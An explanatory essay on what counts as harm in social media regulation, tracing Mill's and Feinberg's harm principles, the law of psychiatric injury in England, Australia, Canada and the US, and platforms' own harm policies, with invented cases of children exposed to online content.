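# What counts as harm in regulating social media: value judgements, measurable injury and the study of platform effects

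## Why laws on online information turn on the word harm

Social media regulation is the set of laws, official codes and court rulings that govern what platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube may show people and how they may connect them. Most of it aims to prevent harm, above all to children. People who sue platforms also claim that the product harmed them, usually through information it showed them or remote dealings with other people, without physical contact. Unlike a punch or a tainted meal, which acts directly on the body, a video affects viewers only through what they see, think and feel, and people disagree about which of the results count as harm.

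The disagreement over what "harm" means has practical consequences because, in liberal political thought, harm is the standard ground on which a state may limit what people do. Whoever defines the word therefore decides much of what the state may restrict.

### The harm principle

The classic statement of this idea comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may compel or restrain an adult only "to prevent harm to others", not for the person's own good. If a man is ruining himself, his neighbours may warn him, argue with him and plead with him, but they may not force him to stop. Mill meant the rule to bind public opinion as well as the law, since he thought social pressure could be just as tyrannical.

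Philosophers call this the harm principle. It allows the state to consider restricting conduct only if the conduct harms others, however foolish or distasteful the public finds it. Harm alone does not justify a restriction, as Mill shows in the last chapter of *On Liberty* with the example of a competitive examination. Whoever wins a place takes it from someone else, who loses real effort and hopes, but Mill thinks society should leave the winner alone unless he used force, fraud or treachery. *Harm Principles* (Edwards, 2014) explains that, for Mill, preventing harm is necessary but not sufficient to justify coercion. A law must also be clear and public, for instance, and must respect basic rights. Edwards adds that several principles share the name. Joel Feinberg's version treats preventing harm as one good reason among others for a criminal law, so a ban could be justified without it.

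Online information is harder to judge, partly because Mill gave speech extra protection. He thought anyone should be free to print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the state might punish a speaker who delivered it to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house. Howard, in *Freedom of Speech* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), reads this as a partial exemption from the harm principle, in which Mill accepted that the printed attack might do harm but would have allowed it because others have time to answer it. It is hard to say whether a recommended video is more like the printed opinion or the speech to the mob. The viewer can stop and think, as a newspaper reader can, but often nobody else sees the same sequence of videos, so nobody is there to answer it.

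Mill limited his harm principle to adults and wrote that society must protect the young against their own actions as well as against injury from outside. Much of the argument over social media concerns minors and so falls under this exception. A legislature that wants to protect children still has to decide what counts as harm to them, and rules written for children often burden adults too, as when a platform checks the age of everyone who signs up.

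Readers of Mill also disagree about whom the state may restrict once it has found harm. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* describes the two camps in detail. One holds that society may interfere only with conduct that itself causes harm. The other holds that society may interfere wherever doing so would prevent harm, which explains why Mill thought the law could make a witness testify or a bystander carry out a rescue. Suppose a stranger posts a cruel video and a platform recommends it. A regulator who takes the first view has to show that the recommendation caused some of the harm, while one who takes the second has to show only that a rule for the platform would have prevented the harm.

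Mill left no definition of harm, so readers have to infer one from his examples, which include theft and wrongful interference with another person's freedom as well as bodily injury. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, on the Victorian Web, points out that once harm extends past bodily injury, it is difficult to find a stopping point that is neither arbitrary nor dependent on values that many people reject. Ten examines the widest definition, R. M. Hare's view that to harm people is to frustrate their desires. On that view, a fanatic who wants a minority gone suffers harm each day the minority stays. Mill plainly did not mean this, and a principle that counted so much as harm would protect nobody's liberty. Stephen K. McLeod calls this a "scope problem", since the principle cannot protect freedom of speech at all unless it distinguishes harming people from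 merely affecting them badly.

### From a broken wrist to public distrust

People attribute effects to online content that range from injuries any doctor would recognise to changes in the mood of a whole country. The examples below are invented, but they are of familiar kinds.

| Effect | Plain example | Physical? | How someone could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm | A boy copies a stunt from a video and breaks his wrist | Yes | X-ray |
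| Diagnosed illness | A girl who follows extreme-diet accounts develops an eating disorder | Partly: weight loss is, fear of food is not | Clinical interview, body weight |
| Distress | A child sees footage of a killing and sleeps badly for a week | Mostly not | Questionnaire, sleep diary |
| Lost standing | A false rumour goes round a group chat and classmates drop the pupil it names | No | Asking classmates whom they spend time with |
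| False belief | A man comes to think that a vaccine contains a microchip | No | Survey question with a known answer |
| Effect on a whole society | After months of false posts about fraud, fewer voters trust the count | No | The same poll, repeated over years |

Distress, loss of reputation, false belief and public distrust are usually intangible, meaning they leave no bodily or financial trace. But they can leave one, as when somebody loses a job because of a rumour.

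A harm can be measurable without being physical, though people often treat the two as the same and assume that anything other than bodily injury is a matter of opinion. Psychologists can score a person's low mood and repeat the measurement a month later, even though the score doesn't record anything that happened to the body. The score also can't settle whether the change was bad enough to justify a law.

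In the reverse case, information leads to physical harm. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in London, took her own life in November 2017 after viewing suicide and self-harm content online, as BBC News reported in *Molly Russell*. The Independent reported that at the end of the inquest in 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that this material had likely worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". English coroners write a report when they see a way to prevent further deaths. Walker sent his, dated 13 October 2022, to the British government and to Pinterest, Meta, Snap and Twitter, and his recommendations included separate platforms for adults and children. Bodily harm means injury or death whatever the cause, so a suicide is bodily harm even if the person was exposed only to pictures and words. Counting only physical harm therefore doesn't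 rule out harm from information.

Mill's writing on harm can be used to argue for or against regulating effects on whole societies. He thought society should put up with "merely contingent" injury, where a person breaks no specific duty and does no perceptible hurt to any identifiable individual. A slow loss of trust in elections looks like this sort of injury, since one can rarely name a voter it hurt. But Mill also wrote that definite damage to "the public" takes conduct out of the province of liberty.

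### Risk and harm

A risk is a chance that harm will follow. The researcher danah boyd, whom Techdirt quotes at length in *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms*, objects that public debate confuses the two. In her view, whether social media harms teenagers is a causal and legalistic question aimed at finding somebody to blame, while whether it can be risky is a question about risks people can learn to manage, as they do with kitchens and busy streets. She grants that better design would help.

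Surveys of children partly support the distinction between risk and harm. Across the countries in a 2020 study by European researchers, fewer children said that something online had bothered or upset them than reported the more common risks, and the London School of Economics (2020) concluded that not all risk results in harm that children report. The latest wave of the same project, EU Kids Online (2026), covered 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries. In that survey, 39% reported encountering content about ways to be very thin, and 23% said that something online had bothered or upset them in the past month. The difference between these figures is not the share of children who were unharmed, because the upset might have had nothing to do with dieting, and a child can be harmed without feeling upset at the time.

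Boyd's distinction does not rule out regulation, because Mill's harm principle allows interference when there is "a definite risk of damage" to others, even if no damage has yet been done. Mill was stricter about interfering with risks that people take themselves. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, since he does not want to fall in the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. Mill made exceptions for children and for anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection, a phrase that critics of endless video feeds could use. He gave no figure for how likely or how grave the damage had to be. Regulators therefore have to set a harm threshold, explicitly or through their decisions, which is the degree of severity or probability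 at which they treat an effect as harm that they may regulate.

### Three questions in one

The statement "Social media harms children" contains three claims: that certain effects count as harm, that children have suffered them, and that social media caused them. The first is normative, meaning it concerns what is good, bad, right or owed, and observation alone cannot settle it. The other two are matters of evidence, though researchers need some idea of what to look for before they can collect any.

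Disputes about harm can concern what caused an injury or whether something counts as an injury at all. Nobody doubts that Molly Russell died or that her death was a harm. The argument was about cause, which was hard to settle because she already had a depressive illness, so Walker spoke of a contribution and did not name a single cause. With the group-chat rumour, everyone may know who started it and which friendships ended, and still disagree about whether losing friends is an injury the law should recognise or an ordinary misery of school. Mill treated the act and its connection to the incitement as separate questions of fact when he discussed people who incite the killing of a tyrant. He would have allowed punishment only if an overt act had followed and was at least probably connected to the incitement.

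Officials do not always distinguish a link from an effect. On 16 June 2026 the European Commission, in *Child safety online*, announced a new survey under a headline about a "link" between screen time and wellbeing, but wrote of a significant "impact" in the opening sentence. In figures the Commission has published from teenagers' own reports, 18% of light weekend users and 44% of heavy ones have sleep problems. This link would appear if screens kept teenagers awake, but also if teenagers who could not sleep picked up their phones.

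A company's claim that there is no evidence of harm can also be ambiguous. The company might mean that nothing in its users' lives changed, that something changed for other reasons, or that the change was too slight to count as harm. Only the last is a value judgement, which further study could not refute.

### A girl and her dieting videos

In an invented case, a platform shows a fifteen-year-old girl dieting videos for three months. Over that time, her score on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression, rises from 6 to 9. The questionnaire has nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, so the highest possible score is 27. The usual cut-off for a closer check by a doctor is 10. She skips some meals, with no medical effect, and sees two of her friends less often. She says she likes the videos.

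She has suffered no bodily harm and has no diagnosis. Her score rose measurably but only slightly, by as much as it would if three answers each moved up one step or a single answer went from "not at all" to "nearly every day". The missed meals are physical events, but they involve no physical injury. The friendships may matter more to her than the score does, but no clinical test would measure them.

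The cause is just as uncertain. To say that the videos made her worse, we need a baseline to compare her condition with. Her score of 6 is one candidate. A better one is the score she would have had after the same three months without the videos, but nobody observed it. Exams or a quarrel with the two friends could also have affected her during those months. She may even have begun to diet first, with the platform's software responding to what she was already watching.

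If she were twenty-five, her liking for the videos would carry great weight. Mill held that an adult's voluntary choice is evidence that what they choose is desirable, or at least endurable, to them. On his principle, her friends could do no more than argue with her about the meals. But she is fifteen, and Mill made an exception for the young. Other people may overrule her for her own good, provided they can say what harm they are preventing.

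## The view that only bodily or clinically proven injury counts

The narrowest view of harm counts only bodily harm and mental illness that a clinician can establish. By that standard, the dieting videos have not harmed the fifteen-year-old girl. People who hold this view can accept that distress hurts and that losing friends matters, but they set the threshold for harm at the point where a doctor could testify that something is wrong.

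### Why draw the line so tightly

Part of the argument is that platforms need fair warning of what a law forbids. If a law fines them for recommending stunts that break bones, their staff can watch a video of boys jumping between roofs and make a decent guess about whether the law covers it. If the law fines them for content that damages "well-being", staff have to guess what a regulator will think, and the safe course is to remove anything that might upset someone. In 1948 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a New York law as too vague. The law had made it a crime to publish collections of "stories of bloodshed and lust" in a way that might incite violence. Justice Antonin Scalia recalled the ruling in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games.

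A diagnosis also gives a court published criteria to check. Two psychiatrists may disagree about whether a patient meets them, but a lawyer can question both on each criterion. The lawyers Hafeez-Baig and English, in *Re-thinking the Requirement for a "Recognisable Psychiatric Illness"*, quote two Australian judges who wanted medical opinion to inform where courts draw the line, so that it would not rest only on "idiosyncratic judicial perception".

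Counting distress as harm also disadvantages unpopular people. An X-ray looks the same whether the boy copied his stunt from a charity's video or a neo-Nazi's, but distress depends on what the audience already thinks. In a town that despises a religious minority, a video of one of the minority's weddings may upset more people than a video demanding the minority's expulsion. If distress is harm, speakers do more harm the more their neighbours hate them, and a law against harm falls hardest on people who need protection from those neighbours. R. M. Hare's fanatic, who suffers as long as the minority stays, raises the same difficulty.

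Scalia thought something similar had happened in the video game case. California had banned the sale of violent games to minors. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, on narrower grounds, but described games full of dismemberment and ethnic killing at some length. Scalia answered that "disgust is not a valid basis for restricting expression", and that Alito's account showed how easily a government might act against the ideas in a game while claiming to act against its effects. He listed earlier targets, including dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate committee that no home was secure while the crime comics industry continued as it was, and he thought Superman was bad for children's ethical development. His example is also a warning to defenders of the narrow view, because a clinician's opinion of a comic book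 is not the clinical evidence of injury that their view requires.

Some legal scholars share the worry, but one could accept their arguments without insisting on a diagnosis. Goldberg (2016), in *Free Speech Consequentialism*, accepts that courts cannot avoid weighing the harms of speech against its value, and argues that they should limit which harms they consider. Wachtell (2008), in *No Harm, No Foul*, thinks speech cases nearly always depend on harm anyway, but would not let the state act against so-called moral harms. Requiring a diagnosis would also make it harder to stretch the definition of harm. Psychologists who write about "concept creep" think that words like harm and trauma have been widening in meaning.

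### Fright, shock and diagnosis in the law of negligence

Judges have applied this limit longest in tort law, which lets people sue over injuries that others cause them. The claims that tested it were about what people saw and feared, so they are a fair comparison with online exposure.

A railway gatekeeper in Victoria, Australia, carelessly invited Mary Coultas to cross the line as a train approached. The train missed her, but she fell ill from the fright and sued. In 1888 the Privy Council in London, the colony's highest court of appeal, rejected her claim. According to a summary of *Victorian Railway Commissioners v Coultas*, the judges thought illness from "mere sudden terror", with no actual physical injury, was too remote a consequence of the carelessness. Sir Richard Couch added that allowing such claims would leave "a wide field opened for imaginary claims".

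Kelly and Goold went back to the judgments for *Who's Afraid of Imaginary Claims?* and concluded that lawyers are mostly wrong to describe the law after *Coultas* as a slow victory over judges who doubted that mental injury was real. Mrs Coultas had miscarried, and doctors of the time understood "nervous shock" as a physical disturbance of the nerves or spine, so the Privy Council had ruled on a purely mental injury that she never claimed. Later judges did not share Couch's suspicion either. The Irish Court of Appeal had already, in 1884, upheld a claim by Byrne, a telegraph superintendent, after a train broke through the wall of his office, though he swore that "a hair of my head was not touched". In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), an English judge allowed a woman's claim for the illness she suffered after a man falsely told her, as a joke, that her husband had been badly hurt in an accident.

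The English courts then extended the rule case by case. In *Dulieu v White* (1901) a van driver had driven his horses through the wall of a London pub, and the pregnant Mrs Dulieu, who was serving behind the bar, became seriously ill. Mr Justice Kennedy accepted her claim. He pointed out that juries had long sorted real from spurious injuries after railway accidents, and he trusted them to keep doing so. But he would compensate only people who had feared for their own safety. The courts dropped that limit in 1925, in a case brought over the death of Mrs Hambrook, who had seen a runaway lorry heading towards where her children were walking. In 1939, when mourners sued over a collision with the hearse at a funeral, the Court of Appeal described shock as "just as really damage to the sufferer as a broken limb". The claimant in *Bourhill v Young* (1943) lost, but the judges agreed that the shock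 had made her ill.

Vines, San Roque and Rumble (2010) are more critical. They argue that the law marginalised psychiatric injury partly because people associated it with women, who have brought most of the claims, and that rules which looked neutral were not neutral in practice. Kelly and Goold's evidence doesn't refute this, because a judge can believe an injury is real and still apply a rule that excludes most of the people who suffer it. The Privy Council's refusal to call a miscarriage a physical injury is an early sign that even deciding what is "bodily" may require judgement.

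The requirement of a diagnosis came late, and almost by accident. In 1970 Lord Denning, in *Hinz v Berry*, offered "recognisable psychiatric illness" as the medical term for nervous shock. In *McLoughlin v O'Brian* (1982) Lord Bridge made it a condition of compensation, so claimants had to prove an illness and could not be compensated for grief, distress or any other normal emotion. The best-known statement of the reason comes from *Alcock* (1991), a case that relatives of victims of the Hillsborough football stadium disaster brought against the police. Hocking and Smith, in *From Coultas to Alcock and Beyond*, quote Lord Oliver, who called grief and the burden of caring for injured relatives "ordinary and inevitable incidents of life" that people must bear without compensation. He added that it would be hurtful to suggest that such grief was any less real. Like his judgment, the narrow view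 claims only to decide who must pay compensation.

### Canada drops the diagnosis

In *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that a person can be compensated for a mental injury without proving a recognised psychiatric condition. Mohsen Saadati's truck was hit in July 2005, in one of five collisions he was in between 2003 and 2009, and by the time of his trial he could not testify. The trial judge found that this crash had not injured him physically and that his own expert psychiatrist's evidence did not establish a psychological injury. But the judge believed the friends and relatives who described how much he had changed, and awarded him $100,000. An appeal court cancelled the award because he had not proved a recognised condition, and the Supreme Court restored it.

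The judges' main argument was about equal treatment. Someone with an injured back does not have to show that the injury has a particular diagnostic label, so requiring a label for a mental injury gives the injured person less protection, and the judges could find no principle that explained the difference. They also distrusted the labels, because psychiatrists disagree about what belongs in their diagnostic manuals and keep revising them. This is a problem for anyone who values fair warning, because a legal threshold tied to a manual can move whenever the manual is revised.

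In passages reprinted by BC Injury Law (2017), a legal blog, the judges wrote that there is "no legally cognizable right to happiness". The disturbance must be "serious and prolonged" and go beyond the ordinary anxieties of living among other people. Expert evidence helps but is not required, and a defendant can point to the lack of a diagnosis as a reason for doubt.

Hafeez-Baig and English think the Canadian court gave trial judges too little guidance on telling serious disturbance from ordinary misery without a medical threshold. They concede that the older rule leaves out people who suffer more than ordinary distress but have no recognised illness, and they doubt that anyone can write a clear test for identifying this group. They propose keeping the requirement of an illness but letting an expert testify to one that the manuals do not yet list. That would widen the English rule while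 still requiring medical evidence. Saadati's case illustrates why they want this requirement, since the judge found an injury that the evidence of Saadati's psychiatrist had failed to establish.

The Canadian rule already covers some injuries caused by information alone. According to the UBC Wiki, an Ontario court accepted in *Snowball v. Ornge* that someone who suffers mental injury on learning of a relative's death may have a claim, even without having witnessed the death.

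### Proof of cause and the old list of injuries in American law

In the United States the argument has been as much about proof as about kinds of injury. California's law set a fine of up to $1,000 for selling or renting a violent game to a minor. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny, its most demanding test, because the law restricted speech based on its content. Under that test, a state must identify an "actual problem" and show that the restriction is necessary to solve it. California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, and asked the Court to let the legislature predict from competing studies that such a link exists. Scalia refused, writing that because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

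Scalia was scathing about the studies, most of them by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. Nearly all of the research showed only correlation, and the effects were tiny. In one experiment, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified that the effects were about the same size as those of television violence, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and a picture of a gun. California had not restricted any of those, which made Scalia doubt that harm was its real concern.

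*Brown* sets a standard that few claims about media and children could meet, since researchers can rarely assign children to years of one kind of entertainment. The standard guards against governments that censor without good evidence, but it can leave children unprotected when a product does harm that existing studies cannot isolate. Alito wanted more caution for this reason, writing that new technology might have effects that show only with time and that legislators may be better placed than judges to assess them. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, would have upheld the law on his own reading of the research. Plaintiffs who challenge a product's design, as in the cases behind the 2026 jury verdicts against platforms, are partly trying to avoid the *Brown* standard.

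A decade later, in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered which non-physical injuries count. TransUnion, a credit agency, had put alerts on the files of people whose first and last names matched names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when a Nissan dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including 1,853 whose misleading reports TransUnion had sent to businesses. The court ruled five to four that, on the main claim, only those 1,853 could seek damages in federal court.

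Under the majority's test, a judge asks whether the injury has a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally accepted as a reason to sue. Physical and financial injuries pass easily, and some intangible ones do too, including damage to reputation, disclosure of private information and intrusion on privacy. The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent out had suffered something close to defamation. For everyone else, Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the file to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. He also rejected the claim that they could collect damages for the mere risk that TransUnion would send the reports later, comparing them to a woman who gets home safely ahead of a reckless driver and so has no injury to sue over.

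So American federal law is wider than the strict narrow view, because a ruined reputation counts without any diagnosis. But like that view, it is meant to keep new injuries from counting. Kavanaugh, quoting a lower court judge, wrote that Congress may give legal recognition to a harm that already exists but cannot "simply enact an injury into existence". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons for a Federal Private Right of Action in US Privacy Law* concluded that the wording of a statute no longer settles which privacy harms a court will hear. The majority left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could be enough, which is close to what a lawyer for an anxious teenager would want to know.

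A test based on tradition is hard for today's legislature to change. It also preserves the gaps in what earlier judges were willing to hear, which for a long time included most mental injuries. The ruling is limited to private suits in federal court, though, so it does not stop Congress from regulating a company, or stop a government agency from enforcing the rules.

### What platforms wrote in their own rules

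Platforms decide far more cases than courts do, under rules they write themselves. In *Safe from "Harm"*, DeCook, Cotter and Kanthawala (2021) collected 270 public documents, including policies, blog posts and help pages, in which Facebook, Twitter and YouTube used the word harm or related terms such as violence and hate. None of the companies defined harm clearly or consistently. They tended to describe it as physical and as happening "offline" or in the "real world", and their standard examples were terrorism and the sexual exploitation of children. In a report on harmful stereotypes, Facebook called the "direct causality" between such posts and real-world violence "uncertain", which is close to Scalia's standard of proof. In the published version, DeCook, Cotter and colleagues (2022) concluded that platforms' judgements of harm centre on "spectacular, physical violence".

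The researchers also noticed that platforms tended to quantify harm. Twitter sorted coordinated harmful activity into low, medium and high severity. Facebook relied on "prevalence", explaining that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour. Prevalence is easy to automate, but it measures exposure to a post rather than the post's effect on those who saw it.

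The study is a critical reading of texts, and it starts from a theory in which the power to define violence is itself a kind of violence, so another reader might sort the same pages differently. The study also found that cyberbullying, which can do harm without physical injury, was among the companies' regular concerns, which complicates its conclusion. The authors suspect that the emphasis on physical harm helps platforms deny responsibility for what happens on their sites. That may be so, but moderators with seconds to decide also have a practical reason to prefer harms they can check. The collection of texts ends in 2021, and the companies have changed their policies since.

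### Does the view depend on separating mind from body?

During oral argument in a case about how close anti-abortion protesters could come to people entering a clinic, Justice Scalia recited the rhyme about sticks and stones and said, "That's the First Amendment." In *Speech, Harm, and the Mind-Body Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*, the philosopher Susan Brison (1998) uses the remark as an example of what is wrong with American free speech law. She argues that judges protect speech partly because they think it affects only the mind, while blows affect the body. She considers this split a philosophical mistake because mental distress also happens to a body. She also challenges what Frederick Schauer called the "lesser harm hypothesis", the idea that speech as a class does less damage than other conduct. Her argument covers only direct injuries from verbal assaults.

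Charles Collier, in *Hate Speech and the Mind-Body Problem* (2001), called this "a new reason for censorship". Brison replied in *Speech and Other Acts* (2004) that she advocates no such thing. The underlying difficulty is that if every mental event is also a bodily one, then irritation at a neighbour's politics is a bodily event too, and the word "physical" no longer separates serious injuries from trivial ones.

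Defenders of the narrow view can accept most of Brison's argument. Judges accepted its philosophical point long ago. In *Bourhill* (1943), Lord Macmillan said that the distinction between mental shock and bodily injury "was never a scientific one", because shock presumably always comes with some physical disturbance. English courts still went on to require a psychiatric illness, citing severity and proof. Brison's argument therefore defeats the version of the view that counts only bodily harm, but not the version that also counts clinically proven psychiatric illness.

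### Protecting speech in spite of harm

The legal scholar Schauer argues that many people define harm narrowly because they want to protect speech and assume that anything that harms others may be restricted. He treats whether speech is harmful and whether it may be restricted as separate questions. His example is Jacob Abrams, an anarchist convicted with others over leaflets they distributed in 1918. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in dissent that the Constitution protected the leaflets, and he made light of the danger they posed. Schauer agrees about the protection but not the danger, because Abrams and his friends had significant links to some of the most violent radicals of the day. Schauer writes in the abstract posted by the Legal History Blog (2020) that Abrams deserved protection "not because he was harmless, but despite the harm". He finds the same pattern in Mill in *On the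 Relation Between Chapters One and Two*, which fits Howard's reading of Mill's corn-dealer example.

On this account, a court can accept that a cruel video injured a child and still hold that the state may not ban it. Scalia did something like this in *Brown*. He attacked the evidence, but he also wrote that legislatures may not create new categories of unprotected speech just because they find the speech too harmful, and he acknowledged that violent games might "present a problem".

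Schauer's approach shifts the dispute from what counts as harm to which harms are grave enough to override the protection of speech. American law does not protect incitement, obscenity or fighting words, and Ronald Turner argues that these accepted exceptions rest partly on judgements about the harm such speech does. The approach also relies heavily on the First Amendment. In countries where courts more readily weigh free expression against other interests, a wide definition of harm can lead to a ban more easily, so the case for a narrow definition is stronger.

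### Intimate images and impaired functioning

The hardest case for the narrow view is a person whose former partner posts naked pictures of her without her consent. She may have no bodily injury or diagnosis, and she may not find out about the pictures for a year. Very few people would say the law has no reason to act until she falls ill.

When a man shares an intimate picture of his partner without her agreement, one reply is that he has wronged her without harming her, and that the state may punish some wrongs on other grounds, such as breach of privacy. This keeps the definition intact but takes away much of its point, since the state is now acting against exposure that the definition leaves out. A better reply is to add the case to a short list of recognised harms. The offence depends on facts that are easy to state and check, namely whether the picture was intimate, whether she agreed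 and whether he shared it. Disclosure of private information was already on Kavanaugh's list. But accepting this reply means admitting that clear rules do not need to rest on physical or clinical injury, and clear rules were the best argument for the narrow view.

Another way to loosen the definition is to ask how well the person can still function. In *Saadati* the Canadian judges suggested looking at how badly an injury had impaired the claimant's thinking and participation in daily activities, how long the impairment lasted, and what effect treatment had. Teachers, employers and friends can testify about this, and a court can compare their testimony with school or work records. This test would cover the middle group that Hafeez-Baig and English worry about. It would not cover the woman in the pictures if she went to work the next morning and carried on, so the list would still be needed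 even if the test replaced the diagnosis.

The change matters for the girl with the dieting videos. An English court would reject her claim because she has no illness. A Canadian court would hear about the skipped meals and the two friends she now sees less often, then decide whether three months of this is serious and prolonged or an ordinary bad patch for a fifteen-year-old. Her doctor and her mother could both help answer that, though they might disagree.

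## The view that harm is a wrongful setback to a person's interests

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a person is harmed when someone wrongfully sets back her interests. On this view, a man who posts naked pictures of his former partner harms her, because she has an interest in deciding who sees her body and he had no right to set back that interest. Feinberg's theory counts this as harm even if she never falls ill and has not yet found out. The case is harder for anyone who requires medical evidence of harm.

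Feinberg set out the theory in *Harm to Others* (1984), the first of four volumes on what a state may make a crime.

### Setbacks that are also wrongs

Feinberg distinguished two senses in which people use the word "harm". In the first, something harms a person by setting back their interests, meaning anything they have a stake in, such as health, money, reputation or a friendship. In the second, one person harms another by wronging them, or treating them unjustly. Feinberg argued that the harm principle should count only cases that are harms in both senses. The political philosopher Andrew Jason Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, summarises this combined sense as "a wrongful setback of interests".

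Defining harm as a setback alone, or as a wrong alone, would cover too much. A bakery that loses its customers to a better bakery suffers a setback, as does the loser in Mill's competitive examination, but nobody has wronged them. A man who promises to return a borrowed ladder on Friday and brings it back on Monday has wronged his neighbour slightly, but the neighbour loses nothing if he never wanted the ladder that weekend.

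Some interests matter more than others because they concern things a person must have to pursue any further goal. In an earlier paper, Feinberg called these "welfare interests". His list in *Harm to Others* starts with health but also includes emotional stability and the ability to make and keep friends. His theory therefore covers much that a clinical definition leaves out.

On this view, the girl who watched the dieting videos was harmed only if her interests were set back and somebody wronged her in the process. Skipped meals and two fading friendships are plausible setbacks, even without a diagnosis. But her mother could prove everything that happened in those three months without showing that anyone wronged her. A woman who films her own lunches for an adult audience probably hasn't. Whether the platform has depends on what it owes a fifteen-year-old. The case for a wrong is strong if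 its staff knew that the videos tended to make girls her age stop eating and kept recommending them. It is much weaker if she searched for the videos herself and the software returned what she asked for.

### Trifles, odds and people who are easily hurt

Most human activity sets somebody back a little, so Feinberg added rules for applying his definition. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, notes that these rules exclude minor harms and address both the probability of harm and harms that add up.

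Feinberg thought the law should ignore trivial harms, because banning them would often do more harm than it prevented. He also thought that the graver a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before the state may act, and that the more valuable the risky conduct is, the more risk people should tolerate.

If ten million teenagers watch a video of a choking game and one in a million dies copying it, the risk to each viewer is tiny. But ten of them die, and the video has almost no value to weigh against their deaths. If a different video makes one in five of those teenagers feel worse about their looks for an hour, it affects two million people, yet Feinberg's rules still give a legislator little reason to ban it. The case for a ban might be stronger if they watched such videos every evening for a year. Cohen suggests that a state may be justified in prohibiting a trivial harm that happens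 constantly, even if punishing any single instance would be excessive.

Feinberg wrote that an unusually vulnerable person, one who "can be blown over by a sneeze", cannot ask the government to stop other people's vigorous but normally harmless activities. Cohen explains that under this definition the fall is a setback but not a harm, because the sneezer has done nothing wrong.

Under this rule, if a thousand girls watch the same dieting videos and one falls ill, the platform can argue in its defence that she was unusually fragile. But someone who sneezes usually has no idea who might fall over, whereas a platform records what each user watches and for how long. Its software may send the most dieting videos to the girl who finds it hardest to stop watching. The ordinary user of a service for teenagers is also a teenager, so a weakness common at fifteen shouldn't count as unusual.

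Feinberg offered no formula for weighing one serious interest against another. He wrote that the legislator must ultimately weigh them "using his own fallible judgment". Harcourt builds on this gap to argue more broadly that the harm principle no longer restrains anyone once both sides can claim some harm.

### Offence

In Feinberg's view, a person can feel disgust, embarrassment or annoyance without any interest suffering, so these states are not harms. He still left room for the law to address them. *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* describes liberalism as the position that criminal law may be used only to prevent harm or offence to other people. On this view, immorality alone gives the state no reason to act.

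The second volume of Feinberg's series, *Offense to Others* (1985), asks the reader to imagine a bus ride on which other passengers do one revolting or embarrassing thing after another. The rider can escape only by getting off. Feinberg considers how strong and lasting the offence is, how many people would share it and how easily they could have avoided it. He weighs these against the value of the conduct to the person doing it and to everyone else. He gives little weight to the complaints of people who seek out what offends them, or who are upset only by knowing that it goes on somewhere.

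Most posts would not be restricted under Feinberg's tests for offence, because a user can scroll past them. A video that plays automatically, or a picture that a stranger sends to a girl's inbox, is closer to his example of offensive behaviour on a bus, which passengers cannot easily avoid. Feinberg thought offence less serious than harm and wanted lighter penalties for it, so a filter or a rule about autoplay fits his approach better than a ban.

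### Hurt without harm

Cohen uses Feinberg's definition to decide what speech a university may restrict, and his answer is relevant to arguments online. He distinguishes pain, hurt and harm. Pain can be good for a person, as after hard exercise. A hurt is always a setback to some interest, whether or not the person feels it. If a colleague blocks a pay rise you never knew was coming, he has hurt you even though you feel nothing. A harm is a hurt that someone wrongfully inflicts.

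A college student might hear a classmate argue that her religion is false, or that the country should never have let her parents in. Cohen grants that this may set back her interest in psychological comfort. But colleges exist to enlarge knowledge through open and honest inquiry, and he holds that taking part in that inquiry is never wrongful. On his view, the discussion does not harm her even if it hurts her, so nobody may use force to stop it. He thinks libel and slander, however, are likely to be harms, even if the publicity leaves the victim richer and more famous.

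Cohen's main addition to Feinberg is to treat harm as an event, whereas most recent writers treat it as the state a person ends up in. Suppose a thief secretly takes $1 a day from your bank account while, unknown to you both, Warren Buffett pays in $100 a day. After a week you are $693 better off, but the thief has still harmed you. Companies often answer complaints by pointing to the friends and support that people find on their platforms. If Cohen is right, a legislator should take those benefits into account, but they don't show that the company harmed nobody.

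Cohen says the same of a trespasser who walks through an empty house, disturbs nothing and leaves. He harms the owner when he enters. If she finds out a week later and is distressed, she suffers a further harm. The woman in the pictures is in the same position as the owner, which explains why the law need not wait until she sees them.

The legal theorists A. P. Simester and Andrew von Hirsch object that this line of thought tends to erase the difference between harming people and wronging them, because anyone can claim an interest in not being wronged. Cohen replies that the owner's interest is in controlling who comes in, and that this interest can be set back without any wrong, as when a stranger enters to save her dog from a fire. The reply works well for houses and bodies, where people already agree on what the owner controls, but less well for a rumour or a recommendation, where people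 disagree about how much control anyone is entitled to.

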